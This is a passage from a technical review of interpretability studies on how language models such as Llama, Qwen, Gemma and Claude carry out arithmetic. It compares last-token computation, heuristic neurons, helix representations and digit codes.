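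The paper says the method worked "in multiple instances" and shows two, 2+3\*3 and 4+8/4, but gives no success rate. The method also selects entries by their effect on the answer it is meant to produce, so some successes are likely whatever the entries normally do. Swapping random entries, or applying the entries found on one expression to others, would show whether the entries encode precedence in general.

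### Calculation at the last token

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked how much exchange between tokens a model needs to solve a problem such as 42+20-15. They mainly studied Llama 3 (8B) and Llama 3.1 (8B), which each have 32 layers, using numbers from 0 to 100, each a single token.

They restricted the model in two ways. The first, context-aware mean ablation, removes whatever a token has learned about the other numbers in the problem. At a chosen layer, it replaces the hidden state hₜ at position t with

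h̃ₜ = average of hₜ over problems with the same token at position t

In 42+20-15, the state at 20 becomes an average over many problems with the same operators and 20 as the second number, but with different first and third numbers. The average still represents a 20 in an addition, but it would erase the sum 62 if the model had stored it there. Simpler methods, such as letting each token in the early layers attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker, destroyed the model's performance. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the early layers also do general work, such as recognizing that the text is an arithmetic problem, which the averages preserve.

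The second restriction limits which tokens can attend to which in later layers. In the final version, the model works in three stages:

1. In layers 0 to 14, no token receives information about the other numbers.
2. In layers 15 and 16, the last token can attend to all the others, while the others can attend only to themselves and the start-of-text marker.
3. In layers 17 to 31, the last token is also cut off from the others and has to finish the calculation alone.

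For A+B+C, this version of Llama 3 (8B) still solved 99.5% of the problems the full model solved. The table gives the full models' accuracy and the share of their correct answers that the restricted versions kept.

| Expression | Llama 3 (8B): accuracy | Llama 3 (8B): kept | Llama 3.1 (8B): accuracy | Llama 3.1 (8B): kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A+B−C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
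| A−B+C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A−B−C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A+B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A−B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 51.8% | 88.9% |
| A×B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| A÷B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |

The weakest three-number case is A−B+C in Llama 3, but the full model solves fewer than a third of those problems. Mamidanna and colleagues suspect Llama 3 handles them inconsistently. Llama 3.1 solves almost all of them and keeps 96.7% under the same restrictions.

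Multiplication is a more serious exception, since Llama 3.1 loses half of its correct answers. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. The restricted Llama 3 kept every correct answer to A+B when the prompt began "The sum of", but at most 2% on short word problems about cookies and on lines of Python code. The full model solved at least 99% of these, so it must use further exchanges between tokens to interpret them. Two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, needed seven or eight layers of transfer and kept only 44% to 79% of their correct answers to two-number problems.

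#### What this says about A+B

Mamidanna and colleagues infer that the model does not compute A+B early, store it at the token for B, and add C later. But the experiment shows only that the model can work without that stored sum, and it may normally use another route that does store it.

The researchers' analysis of single attention heads makes a stored sum less likely. They removed the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 from the restricted model one by one, always choosing the head whose removal did the least damage. For A+B+C, the last five heads were enough for 95.5% accuracy. Among these five, one attended from the last token mainly to A, another to B and a third to C. If the token for B already held A+B, separate attention to A would be unnecessary. The same five heads were the last remaining when the researchers repeated the procedure on the full model, where they gave 98.8% accuracy.

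Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found the same boundary in Llama 3 (8B) using different methods and sums of two numbers. Copying the last token's hidden state from one problem into another changed the answer to the first problem's answer if done after the boundary, but never if done before it. Copying the states of all the other tokens showed the opposite pattern. Turning off attention in every layer after the boundary preserved at least 99.9% of the correct answers, but starting one layer earlier reduced accuracy to about zero. The two studies number layers differently, but the last attention step the model needs is the same in both.

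### Stages across positions or across layers

All for One rules out composition that stores the intermediate result at an earlier token, or at least shows that it is unnecessary. The model could still compose at the last token. After that token has collected A, B and C, it passes through 15 more layers, and the model could compute a partial result in one of them and use it in a later one. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues apparently found intermediate results at the last token in the later part of the network, which is where they would be if the model composed this way.

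For 2+3\*3, the early layers might encode that the multiplication comes first, attention might then bring all three numbers to the last token, and the MLPs there might produce 9 and then 11. The averaging in All for One would preserve the early encoding of precedence because it keeps the operators fixed. The damage from removing attention in layer 0 doesn't contradict that study either, because setting the attention output to zero also removes the general information that the averages preserve. Mamidanna and colleagues likewise found that their own cruder methods failed completely.

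The two studies use different types of expression, however. The three-number problems in All for One use only addition and subtraction. A−B+C is a sum of signed numbers, so a network can combine all three at once without computing A−B, much as the shortcut on shuffled steps does. In 2+3\*3, the 2 must be added to a product, which makes computing 9 first more useful. Mamidanna and colleagues also used the logit lens to look only for the final answer, which became visible around layer 24, and not for A+B. Nobody has yet run the averaging test on expressions that mix addition with multiplication.

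Even if the explanation is right, it may not apply to every problem. The lens showed no intermediate result for 36.4% of the expressions that Llama 3.2 solved. The model may have solved some of these directly, as Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest for certain two-step tasks, or the lens may have failed to detect the result.

#### Evidence against stages across layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) doubt that pretrained models compose across layers at all. If models did, the later steps of a calculation should rely on later layers. To test this in Llama 3.1 (8B), the researchers replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an uninformative average and measured how much the prediction changed. In a multi-step arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all afterwards. Numbers needed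 only for later steps did not remain important into later layers than the other numbers, so the researchers concluded that the model was not composing.

But this test shows when information about the numbers leaves their own tokens, not what the model does with it next. A model that collects all the numbers at the last token around the middle layers and only then combines them one after another would give the same result.

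Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the model computing in stages at the last token. In Llama 3.1 (70B), they skipped one layer and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed those outputs relatively little, though it affected the final prediction. If one late layer produced 9 and another used it to get 11, skipping the first should disrupt the second. However, the experiment used ten school word problems, so it did not specifically test expressions that the model must answer at once.

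Not all transformers show this pattern. Csordás and colleagues also trained smaller models from scratch on the Mathematics Dataset, which Russin and colleagues had also used. In all of these models, later steps used deeper layers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly did not produce this effect. Training on general text may therefore lead to a different way of calculating than training on arithmetic alone.

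### A strong and a weak arithmetic model

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) compared two models that are old by current standards, one good at arithmetic and one bad at it. They applied the logit lens at the last token, after attention and after the MLP in every layer.

| Problems | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 99 | 97% | 8% |
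| Addition, numbers up to 520 | 79% | 0% |
| Subtraction, numbers up to 99 | 100% | 6% |
| Subtraction, numbers up to 520 | 95% | 0% |

In GPT-NeoX-20B, attention and the MLPs had different roles. Each of the two operands was the top token after attention in some layer in just under half of the larger additions, but neither appeared among the top tokens after an MLP. The correct answer emerged gradually through the MLPs from about layer 35 of 44. In GPT-2 XL, the readings after attention and after the MLPs were much alike, and the operands appeared in both. Baeumel and colleagues think that this separation of roles is crucial for successful arithmetic. But the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in size and training data, so it can't show that the separation causes the difference in skill.

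In the same study, information about the operator evidently arrived more than 20 layers before the logit lens showed it. For the larger additions, the plus sign became a reliable top token only at layer 37, but replacing the attention output in layer 14 with that from a subtraction lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. The intermediate results that appear in layers 16 to 27 of Llama 3.2 may likewise exist earlier in another form.

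Baeumel and colleagues extended the test to three numbers, such as 75+16-48, but GPT-NeoX-20B got at most 12% of these right. In 62% of the three-number problems, at most one operand ever appeared as the top token in the lens. They suggest that the model fails because too little of the input reaches the last token. This explanation is doubtful because the lens also showed just one operand in 64% of the two-number problems, and the model solved most of those. An operand can evidently reach the last token without appearing in the lens.

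### When the model may write out its steps

Language models can usually write out their working before they answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied when the variables' values become decodable as a model does this. A typical problem is A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?. Three worked examples showed the models how to proceed, which for this problem meant copying the equation for B, writing B=5, substituting the 5 into the equation for A, and writing A=6. Kudo and colleagues trained a linear probe for each token and layer on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no equations with the training problems.

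The table gives the probes' best accuracy over all layers and tokens, before and after the model started writing, for five of the nine models.

| Model | B: before | B: while writing | A: before | A: while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 50.5% | 100% | 17.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 67.4% | 100% | 17.8% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 29.6% | 100% | 26.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 33.2% | 95.4% | 17.8% | 93.2% |
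| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 28.9% | 100% | 17.8% | 100% |

The 17.8% accuracy recurs across unrelated models, so it is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. In Qwen2.5 (7B), probe accuracy for each value passed 90% only about one token before the model wrote that value. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for word problems, where the best probes recovered 80% to 90% of the correct results at each written step's equals sign.

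Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching in Qwen2.5 (7B). The final answer depended strongly on the hidden states at the latest written steps and hardly at all on those in the problem statement. For example, changing the states at B=2+3 in the problem statement had almost no effect on the written B=5, but changing them at the copied equation just before it did have an effect. They concluded that the model computes its answers as it writes, so the written steps reflect the actual calculation. The format encourages this, because a model that has just copied an equation can use the copy instead of the original.

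#### The same problems without written steps

When Qwen2.5 (7B) had to answer immediately, it got 77.8% of the problems right, and no probe reached 90% for either value. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) tested whether this model carries the value of B forward from its equation, and found that even a digit in an irrelevant sentence leaves a recoverable trace at the end of the prompt. A probe there therefore can't show whether the model carries B forward.

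Merin therefore used pairs of problems with the same answer but different intermediate values. For example, a=2+b, b=4+1 and a=4+b, b=2+1 both give a=7, but b is 5 in the first and 3 in the second. If the model stores b somewhere after its equation, copying the stored value from the second problem into the first should make it compute 2+3 and answer 5 instead of 7. Merin replaced the whole hidden state in every layer at all five positions between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. The model gave the predicted answer in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at the differing digit produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

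So Qwen2.5 (7B) does not carry b forward on its own. This agrees with All for One and comes from a model family that splits numbers into digits and that Mamidanna and colleagues' methods could not handle. The agreement is incomplete because, in pairs with the same first number but different answers, replacing the five positions produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly through the equals sign. The model may therefore begin to form the answer, or hold some copied digits, slightly before the last token.

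The same model does store an intermediate result at an earlier token when the task is factual. When asked for the capital of the country where a given city is located, it identifies the country at the city's name. When Merin swapped only the directions that encode the country at that token, the answer changed to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs.

In the arithmetic problems, the information at the digit tokens affected the answer through layer 23 of 28, so the model puts the answer together late. Merin points out that a model using a memorized table of complete problems could also read all the digits late. With three single digits and two operators that can each be plus or minus, such a table would need at most 4,000 rows.

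## How pretrained language models carry out a single operation

Once a model has gathered 226, the minus sign and 68 at its last token, it still has to produce 158. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude that the four pretrained models they studied do this by combining many neurons, which they call a bag of heuristics. Each neuron fires for a simple numerical pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and makes matching answers a little more likely. They conclude that the models neither recall 226-68 as a stored fact nor subtract column by column with borrowing. Other researchers describe similar calculations in terms of small memorized tables or numbers arranged on circles.

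### Finding the neurons that matter

Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3 (8B), on problems with two numbers from 0 to 300 that the model answered correctly. They first looked for the circuit, the small set of components that produces the answers. They used activation patching on one component at a time, for example replacing its output on 226-68 with its output on 21+17, and measured how far the prediction moved from 158 towards 38. If r is the right answer, r′ is the other problem's answer, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement, the effect is

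E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

A component scores highly if replacing it makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

Three attention heads mattered for all four operations. One copies the first number to the last token, another the second number, and the third the operator. Blocking the information that the number and operator tokens had received from earlier tokens made no difference, so the heads pass on only each token's own information, as one would expect from Mamidanna and colleagues' results. Probes could reliably pick out the answer from 1,000 candidates only at the last token, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward. Few attention heads matter after that point, so the MLPs must do most of the calculating.

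To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average over all problems. They then divided the right answer's score by the highest score of any token. If N is this ratio, the circuit's faithfulness is

F = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_full − N_none)

where N_full is the ratio for the intact model and N_none is the ratio when averages replace every component. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20 to reach 0.90. A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of the problems right. It depends on how close the right answer comes to the top score, so a circuit that ranks 157 just above 158 still does well.

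This circuit included every MLP, so the next step was to divide the MLPs into neurons. An MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

output = Σ (activation of neuron n) × vₙ

A neuron's activation depends on the problem, but its vector vₙ is fixed, and the logit lens shows which answers vₙ promotes. In each layer from 16 onwards, 200 neurons (about 1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. Each operation has its own set of neurons, and the sets for two operations overlap by 54% on average, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

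### Following 226-68

Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each important neuron fires and sorted the patterns into five types.

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number lies in an interval | result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | a number leaves a certain remainder | result divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | a number's digits match a template | second number ends in 8 |
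| Identical operands | both numbers are equal | favours 0 in subtraction |
| Multiple results | the answer is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

The first three types can apply to either of the two numbers in the problem or to the result.

Several of the published neurons should fire for 226-68 if they follow their reported patterns. In the first MLP, one neuron fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another fires for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. At the last token, neuron 360 in layer 16 fires when the second number ends in 8. Its output vector raises the scores of unrelated numbers such as 369 and 271, so it probably supplies information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues call this an indirect heuristic. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is a direct heuristic. It fires for results from 150 to 180, which include the answer, 158, and raises the scores of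 those numbers. Neuron 1647 in layer 29 should not fire, because it responds to results divisible by 8 and 158 leaves a remainder of 6.

None of these neurons singles out 158. The range neuron boosts 31 different answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a second neuron boosts results ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 would then be boosted by both. A third invented neuron, which boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, would put 158 ahead, since 168 leaves 0 and 178 leaves 1. The real model adds up many such contributions, some of which may be missing or wrong.

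To label neurons automatically, Nikankin and colleagues compared all the problems that fit a candidate pattern with an equal number that activated a neuron most strongly. The neuron got the pattern's label if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, so up to 40% of a labelled neuron's strongest problems can fall outside its pattern. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons got at least one label. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the types from patterns that people can recognise.

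### Removing the heuristics

If the labels are useful, removing all the neurons with one label should mostly reduce accuracy on problems that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues tested each label on 100 problems that fitted and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, generally more than on the others. They attribute the remaining accuracy to neurons not firing for every problem they should, and to the support each problem also gets from heuristics of other types.

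They then removed neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a given problem, which damaged the model much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. The test is somewhat circular for direct heuristics, because the labelling procedure partly depends on how much a neuron raises the right answer's score. Removing neurons chosen partly for supporting 158 should make 158 less likely, whether or not "results from 150 to 180" describes them well. But the same neurons support many different problems, which rules out a separate stored row for each problem.

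Llama 3 (8B) correctly answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions, with division scored only on the whole-number part of the answer. In a comparison of 50 solved and 50 unsolved problems, the unsolved ones had more neurons with matching heuristics on average, so wrong answers did not come from a shortage of heuristics. Those neurons together gave the right answer slightly less support than in the solved problems.

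The heuristics also developed gradually in training. Nikankin and colleagues studied this in Pythia (6.9B), which has public copies from different stages of training. Between steps 23,000 and 143,000, more and more of the final heuristic neurons appeared. Those already present accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at each stage. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues' small network memorized sums before it learned a rule. But the Pythia analysis starts at step 23,000, so it could have missed an earlier period of memorization. Pythia was also weak at arithmetic, scoring only 30% on addition and 4% on subtraction at the end of training.

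All four models encode numbers such as 226 as single tokens. Column subtraction needs separate digits, so a model with one token per digit might learn it more easily. Nikankin and colleagues say their conclusions may not apply to such models.

### The same neurons in words and code

A model's accuracy depends on the problem's format. Llama 3 (8B) solved 75.4% of a set of multiplications written in symbols, 96.9% of them written in Python code and 65.3% written as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the model uses different neurons for each format. They ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer in each format and looked for those that ranked highly in all three. The rankings agreed best on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

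When the researchers averaged out every neuron from layer 16 onwards except the shared ones, the model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction. Averaging out only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance. The researchers left attention and the earlier layers unchanged in both tests.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying from code or word problems into symbolic problems repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. For division, copying from word problems repaired about 90%, while the results from code varied. Copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

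The researchers infer from this that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from different activations within it. The repairs show that the same neurons can produce the answer in either format. They are weaker evidence about where the failed run went wrong, because the copied activations come from a run in which the model had already found the answer. Copying them would have corrected the output even if attention had fetched the wrong number in the failed run. The formats probably differ in the earlier steps, since Mamidanna and colleagues' restricted model handled direct sums but almost no word problems or code.

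The neurons' labels were less stable than their effects. For addition problems, 53.9% of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats. Only 20% to 25% did for the other operations, and the average over all four was 30.6%. Partial agreement was much higher, as the types assigned in any two formats had an average overlap of 0.75. A neuron's label therefore depends partly on the problems researchers use to assign it.

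### Lookup-table features in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a more organised set of heuristics in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced how the features influenced one another as the model answered a prompt, and tested some of these connections by changing the features' activity in the original model.

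For 36+59, they found two main paths that run in parallel:

1. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. The model doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1 from 6+9, because the approximate sum already includes it. This method gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. With a larger error, the answer can be wrong by exactly 10.

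When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But the features active in that conversation followed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a different process.

The feature for 6+9 works like one cell in a table of last digits. The full table has 100 cells, compared with 10,000 for all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. To build such a table, a model needs something between the separate operands and their sum. A simple neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. If attention has brought in the operands separately, the total has the form g(a) + h(b). Suppose that a neuron is meant to fire only when the sum is 12, with its threshold at zero. Then

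[g(7) + h(5)] + [g(8) + h(4)] = [g(7) + h(4)] + [g(8) + h(5)]

Suppose a neuron adds a contribution from each operand and fires when the total is positive. Its totals for 7+5 and 8+4 then add up to the same amount as its totals for 7+4 and 8+5. If it fires for both 7+5 and 8+4, it must also fire for 7+4 or 8+5, which don't equal 12. A neuron that fires only for a single pair, such as 7+5, doesn't have this problem, and a later layer can combine the pairs that give the same sum. This argument leaves out the rescaling between layers, and it doesn't apply directly to Llama's MLPs, whose neurons multiply two weighted sums together.

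Claude also uses the 6+9 feature outside written sums. In a table of astronomical observations, the feature was active where a period began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, so the end time was likely to be minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6+9 feature with the 9+9 feature, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which a stored copy of the citation would not explain.

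The outputs of such features can also serve as intermediate results. In (4+5)\*3, the features for 4+5 support the answer 9 directly, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help the model continue to 27. The compositional strategy predicts this pattern, with a small table supplying the value of a sub-expression. Lindsey and colleagues call this evidence, a traced graph for a single expression, suggestive. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

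### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first examined how language models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia (6.9B) and Llama 3.1 (8B) on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These models have Fourier features, which Nanda and colleagues had already found in small networks. The strongest periods include 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Period 2 separates odd from even, and period 10 gives the last digit. The models' representations also contain a part that grows steadily with the number.

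Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the hidden state for a number a as h(a) = C B(a), where C is a fitted matrix and B(a) lists a itself together with

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With one period, these values trace a helix. With four periods, each number has a position on four circles. On each circle, adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. For example, on the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, their angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95.

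To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a problem with one number changed, inserted the fitted vector for the original number, and measured how much the original answer's score rose. For GPT-J, the table compares the helix, which has nine components, with the real hidden state and with the part of that state along the nine directions in which the states vary most.

| Problem | Real state | Nine main directions | Helix |
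|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| x, given x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix does well on addition and subtraction but does worse than the nine main directions on three of the other tasks, so the model must use some structure in those three that the helix leaves out. As a control, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, which had no useful effect. For addition, removing the helix from the hidden state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

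To add a and b, GPT-J first uses attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, to bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a+b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to solve 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced those neurons' inputs with fitted curves that had the same four periods, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

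Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add a and b by turning the helices that represent them into a helix for a+b. They call this the Clock algorithm, after the method in small networks. They did not isolate the step that combines the helices, but their best guess is that it uses trigonometric identities. The evidence is weaker in Llama 3.1, perhaps because its MLPs are different.

The good fit of the a+b helix could arise from more than one mechanism. By the later layers, the last token's state has to reflect the answer in some way. If the output vectors for numbers are roughly periodic, many separate neurons that each favour certain answers would add up to something like a helix.

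### Codes for separate digits

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the errors models make. They report that for 132+238+324+139, which equals 833, models are more likely to give wrong answers such as 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 (8B)'s wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one incorrect digit. The model also added seven two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, and there are too many such problems (about 10¹⁴) for it to have stored them whole.

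The model made similar mistakes when it had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was wrong in 6% of cases when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If it compared quantities along a line, it should tell 121 from 171 much more easily than 121 from 122. Levy and Geva therefore doubt that language models calculate with quantities the way Maltoni and Ferrara suggested for their small network.

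To find out how the models represent numbers, researchers trained a separate probe for each digit. Each probe maps the hidden state to a point on a circle, where digit d belongs at 36d degrees. Averaged over layers, the probes recovered every digit for 91% of unseen numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral 7B. Similar probes for base 5 digits reached 67% and 72%, while those for the other small bases stayed at or below 16%. Circular probes for the whole number were right at most about 1% of the time. Mistral reads each digit as a separate token and Llama 3 doesn't, so the digit representation can't come only from how the models split numbers into tokens.

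These results fit the helix better than the contrast between digits and whole numbers suggests. The circle with period 10 gives the units digit. On a circle with period 100, the numbers from 30 to 39 all lie within 16.2 degrees of the group's midpoint, and the next group's midpoint is 36 degrees away. A probe can therefore rotate this circle and round to the nearest tens digit without error, at least if there is no noise. A circle with period 1,000 gives the hundreds digit in the same way.

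The helix can also produce errors of exactly 10. If the four circles have equal weight and the correct answer scores 4, an answer wrong by 1 scores about 1.1, but an answer wrong by 10 scores 3.8. An answer wrong by 100 also scores 4, so only the straight-line part of the helix can distinguish it from the correct answer. Claude's two paths can also produce errors of 10 when the approximate path is inaccurate. The pattern of mistakes is therefore good evidence against calculation with quantities alone, but it doesn't favour digits over circles or tables.

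Levy and Geva also tried to change individual digits. They gave Llama 3 problems such as 375+0 and turned the tens digit halfway round its circle in layer 3, which should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in only 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the units and hundreds. In about half of the cases, the answer was close to the target. Similar changes along a straight line worked less than 1% of the time. The model evidently makes some use of the circles, but it may also hold the number in another form or have passed some of the information on before layer 3.

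Another possible reason for the low success rate is that the digit codes are not independent. Yan edited the digits of sums in Llama 3 (8B) after the last token had received both operands. To change 423 to 453, for instance, Yan subtracted a direction for "tens digit 2" and added one for "tens digit 5". This worked well if both directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit as the sum being edited. Directions from sums with a different hundreds digit mostly failed but worked after a suitable rotation. Random rotations did not help. Yan changed answers in later layers, whereas Levy and Geva changed an operand near the start, so the comparison is only suggestive.

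### A shared code in rotated coordinates

Juan and colleagues found a similar relationship between different tasks in Gemma 4 12B. The model can get 52 from 17+35 or from 91-39, and it can read either problem as text or in an image. The researchers ran distributed alignment search separately for each of the four combinations of operation and format and found four sets of 22 controlling directions. Swaps along each set changed the complete answer as intended in 69% to 86% of cases within that set's own task.

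To see whether text and images use the same directions, they took the directions from one task and made swaps along them in another. They measured the result as

recovery = (borrowed − random) / (own − random)

where each term is the success rate with the borrowed directions, random directions or the task's own directions. Between text and images with the same operation, recovery was 53.2%. They then measured how the state changes from one answer to another in the first task, rotated and rescaled this change, and applied it in the second. Recovery on new problems rose to 91.4%. Rotation without rescaling gave 71.8%, while rescaling without rotation gave less than 1%. Switching between addition and subtraction mattered less, since direct reuse within text or within images recovered 77.3%.

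These results show a weakness of representational similarity analysis, the method that Russin and colleagues used, and of related measures such as centered kernel alignment. If Q is a rotation, then

‖Qx − Qy‖ = ‖x − y‖

so rotating all the vectors leaves every distance unchanged. But a later neuron in the same network responds to fixed directions, and may not recognise a rotated copy of the same code. Similarity scores can't reveal this difference. They can also be high just because two tasks are about to produce the same digit.

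Juan and colleagues addressed the second problem by comparing distances between numbers along 13 directions that don't affect the digit the model is about to write. These distances still agreed across tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.765. But random sets of 13 directions that also had no effect on that digit reached 0.545. Much of the similarity would therefore have appeared almost anywhere in the hidden state, so the researchers relied on swaps instead.

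Gemma also shows that a clear circular pattern can be a poor guide to what a model uses. From about layer 35, its hidden states for sums are arranged in a circle by the sum's last digit. Yet swapping the 11 controlling directions closest to the Fourier features recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 (8B). Moving the state directly along the Fourier features made the intended number the top prediction 52% of the time in Llama but only about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance.

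The 23% may understate how much number information those directions carry. Gemma writes its answer one digit at a time, and a swap counts as successful only if every digit is correct, whereas Llama writes the answer as a single token. Gemma's other 11 directions recovered only about 7% on their own, so the model evidently needs both groups.

The Gemma experiments show more about how the model represents an answer than about how it calculates one. The swaps take place in layer 43 of 48, and the 13 directions have the same number geometry when the model only has to repeat a number. The study's multiplication results show more about the calculation. In Gemma, the rough size of a product becomes decodable before its exact value. Swaps also showed that the model uses quantities like the partial results of the school method, at different depths. For 47\*6, these are 7\*6 = 42 and then 4\*6 plus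 the carried 4, which is 28, giving 282. Changing the second quantity rarely produced a complete new answer, so multiplication seems to depend on several partial results spread over the layers.

### Rival accounts or different scales

For sums of small numbers in GPT-J, the heuristics and the helix are largely two descriptions of the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark described a neuron's input before the activation function, while Nikankin and colleagues plotted its output. Suppose a neuron's input follows a cosine with period 10 that peaks at 8. The input is 1 for numbers ending in 8 and 0.81 for numbers ending in 7 or 9, so if the neuron fires only above 0.9, it is a heuristic neuron for numbers ending in 8. Similarly, a cosine with period 100 plus a linear term can produce a neuron that responds to a range of numbers. The two studies also agree on where GPT-J computes the sum. Nikankin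 and colleagues could decode the answer from layer 17, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found the sum forming in layers 14 to 18.

Small lookup tables could perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark did not isolate. On the circle with period 10, features for pairs of last digits, such as 6+9, would give the same result as the trigonometric identities. The approximate features in Claude would then correspond to the circle with the longest period and the linear component. This is a conjecture because it combines results from different models.

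The circle and heuristic-neuron descriptions do not match everywhere. Llama 3 has a neuron for results divisible by 8, but the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all repeat after 100, so they give 8 and 108 the same position. Only 8 is divisible by 8, so the neuron must also depend on something else. The helix fits multiplication and division less well, while Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons for all four operations. An account based on circles leaves even more unexplained in Gemma.

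The two accounts also disagree about how the calculation is organised. In the Clock algorithm, the model first forms a single representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. In a bag of heuristics, neurons can support answers independently, and the model need not represent the exact sum before combining their contributions. Existing experiments don't settle this, because either process could produce a hidden state that depends on the answer. One could test it by changing the a+b helix in a middle layer and recording which heuristic neurons respond. If the later neurons read from the helix, they should all switch to patterns that match the new sum, but if they compute their patterns from the operands, many should continue to support the old sum.
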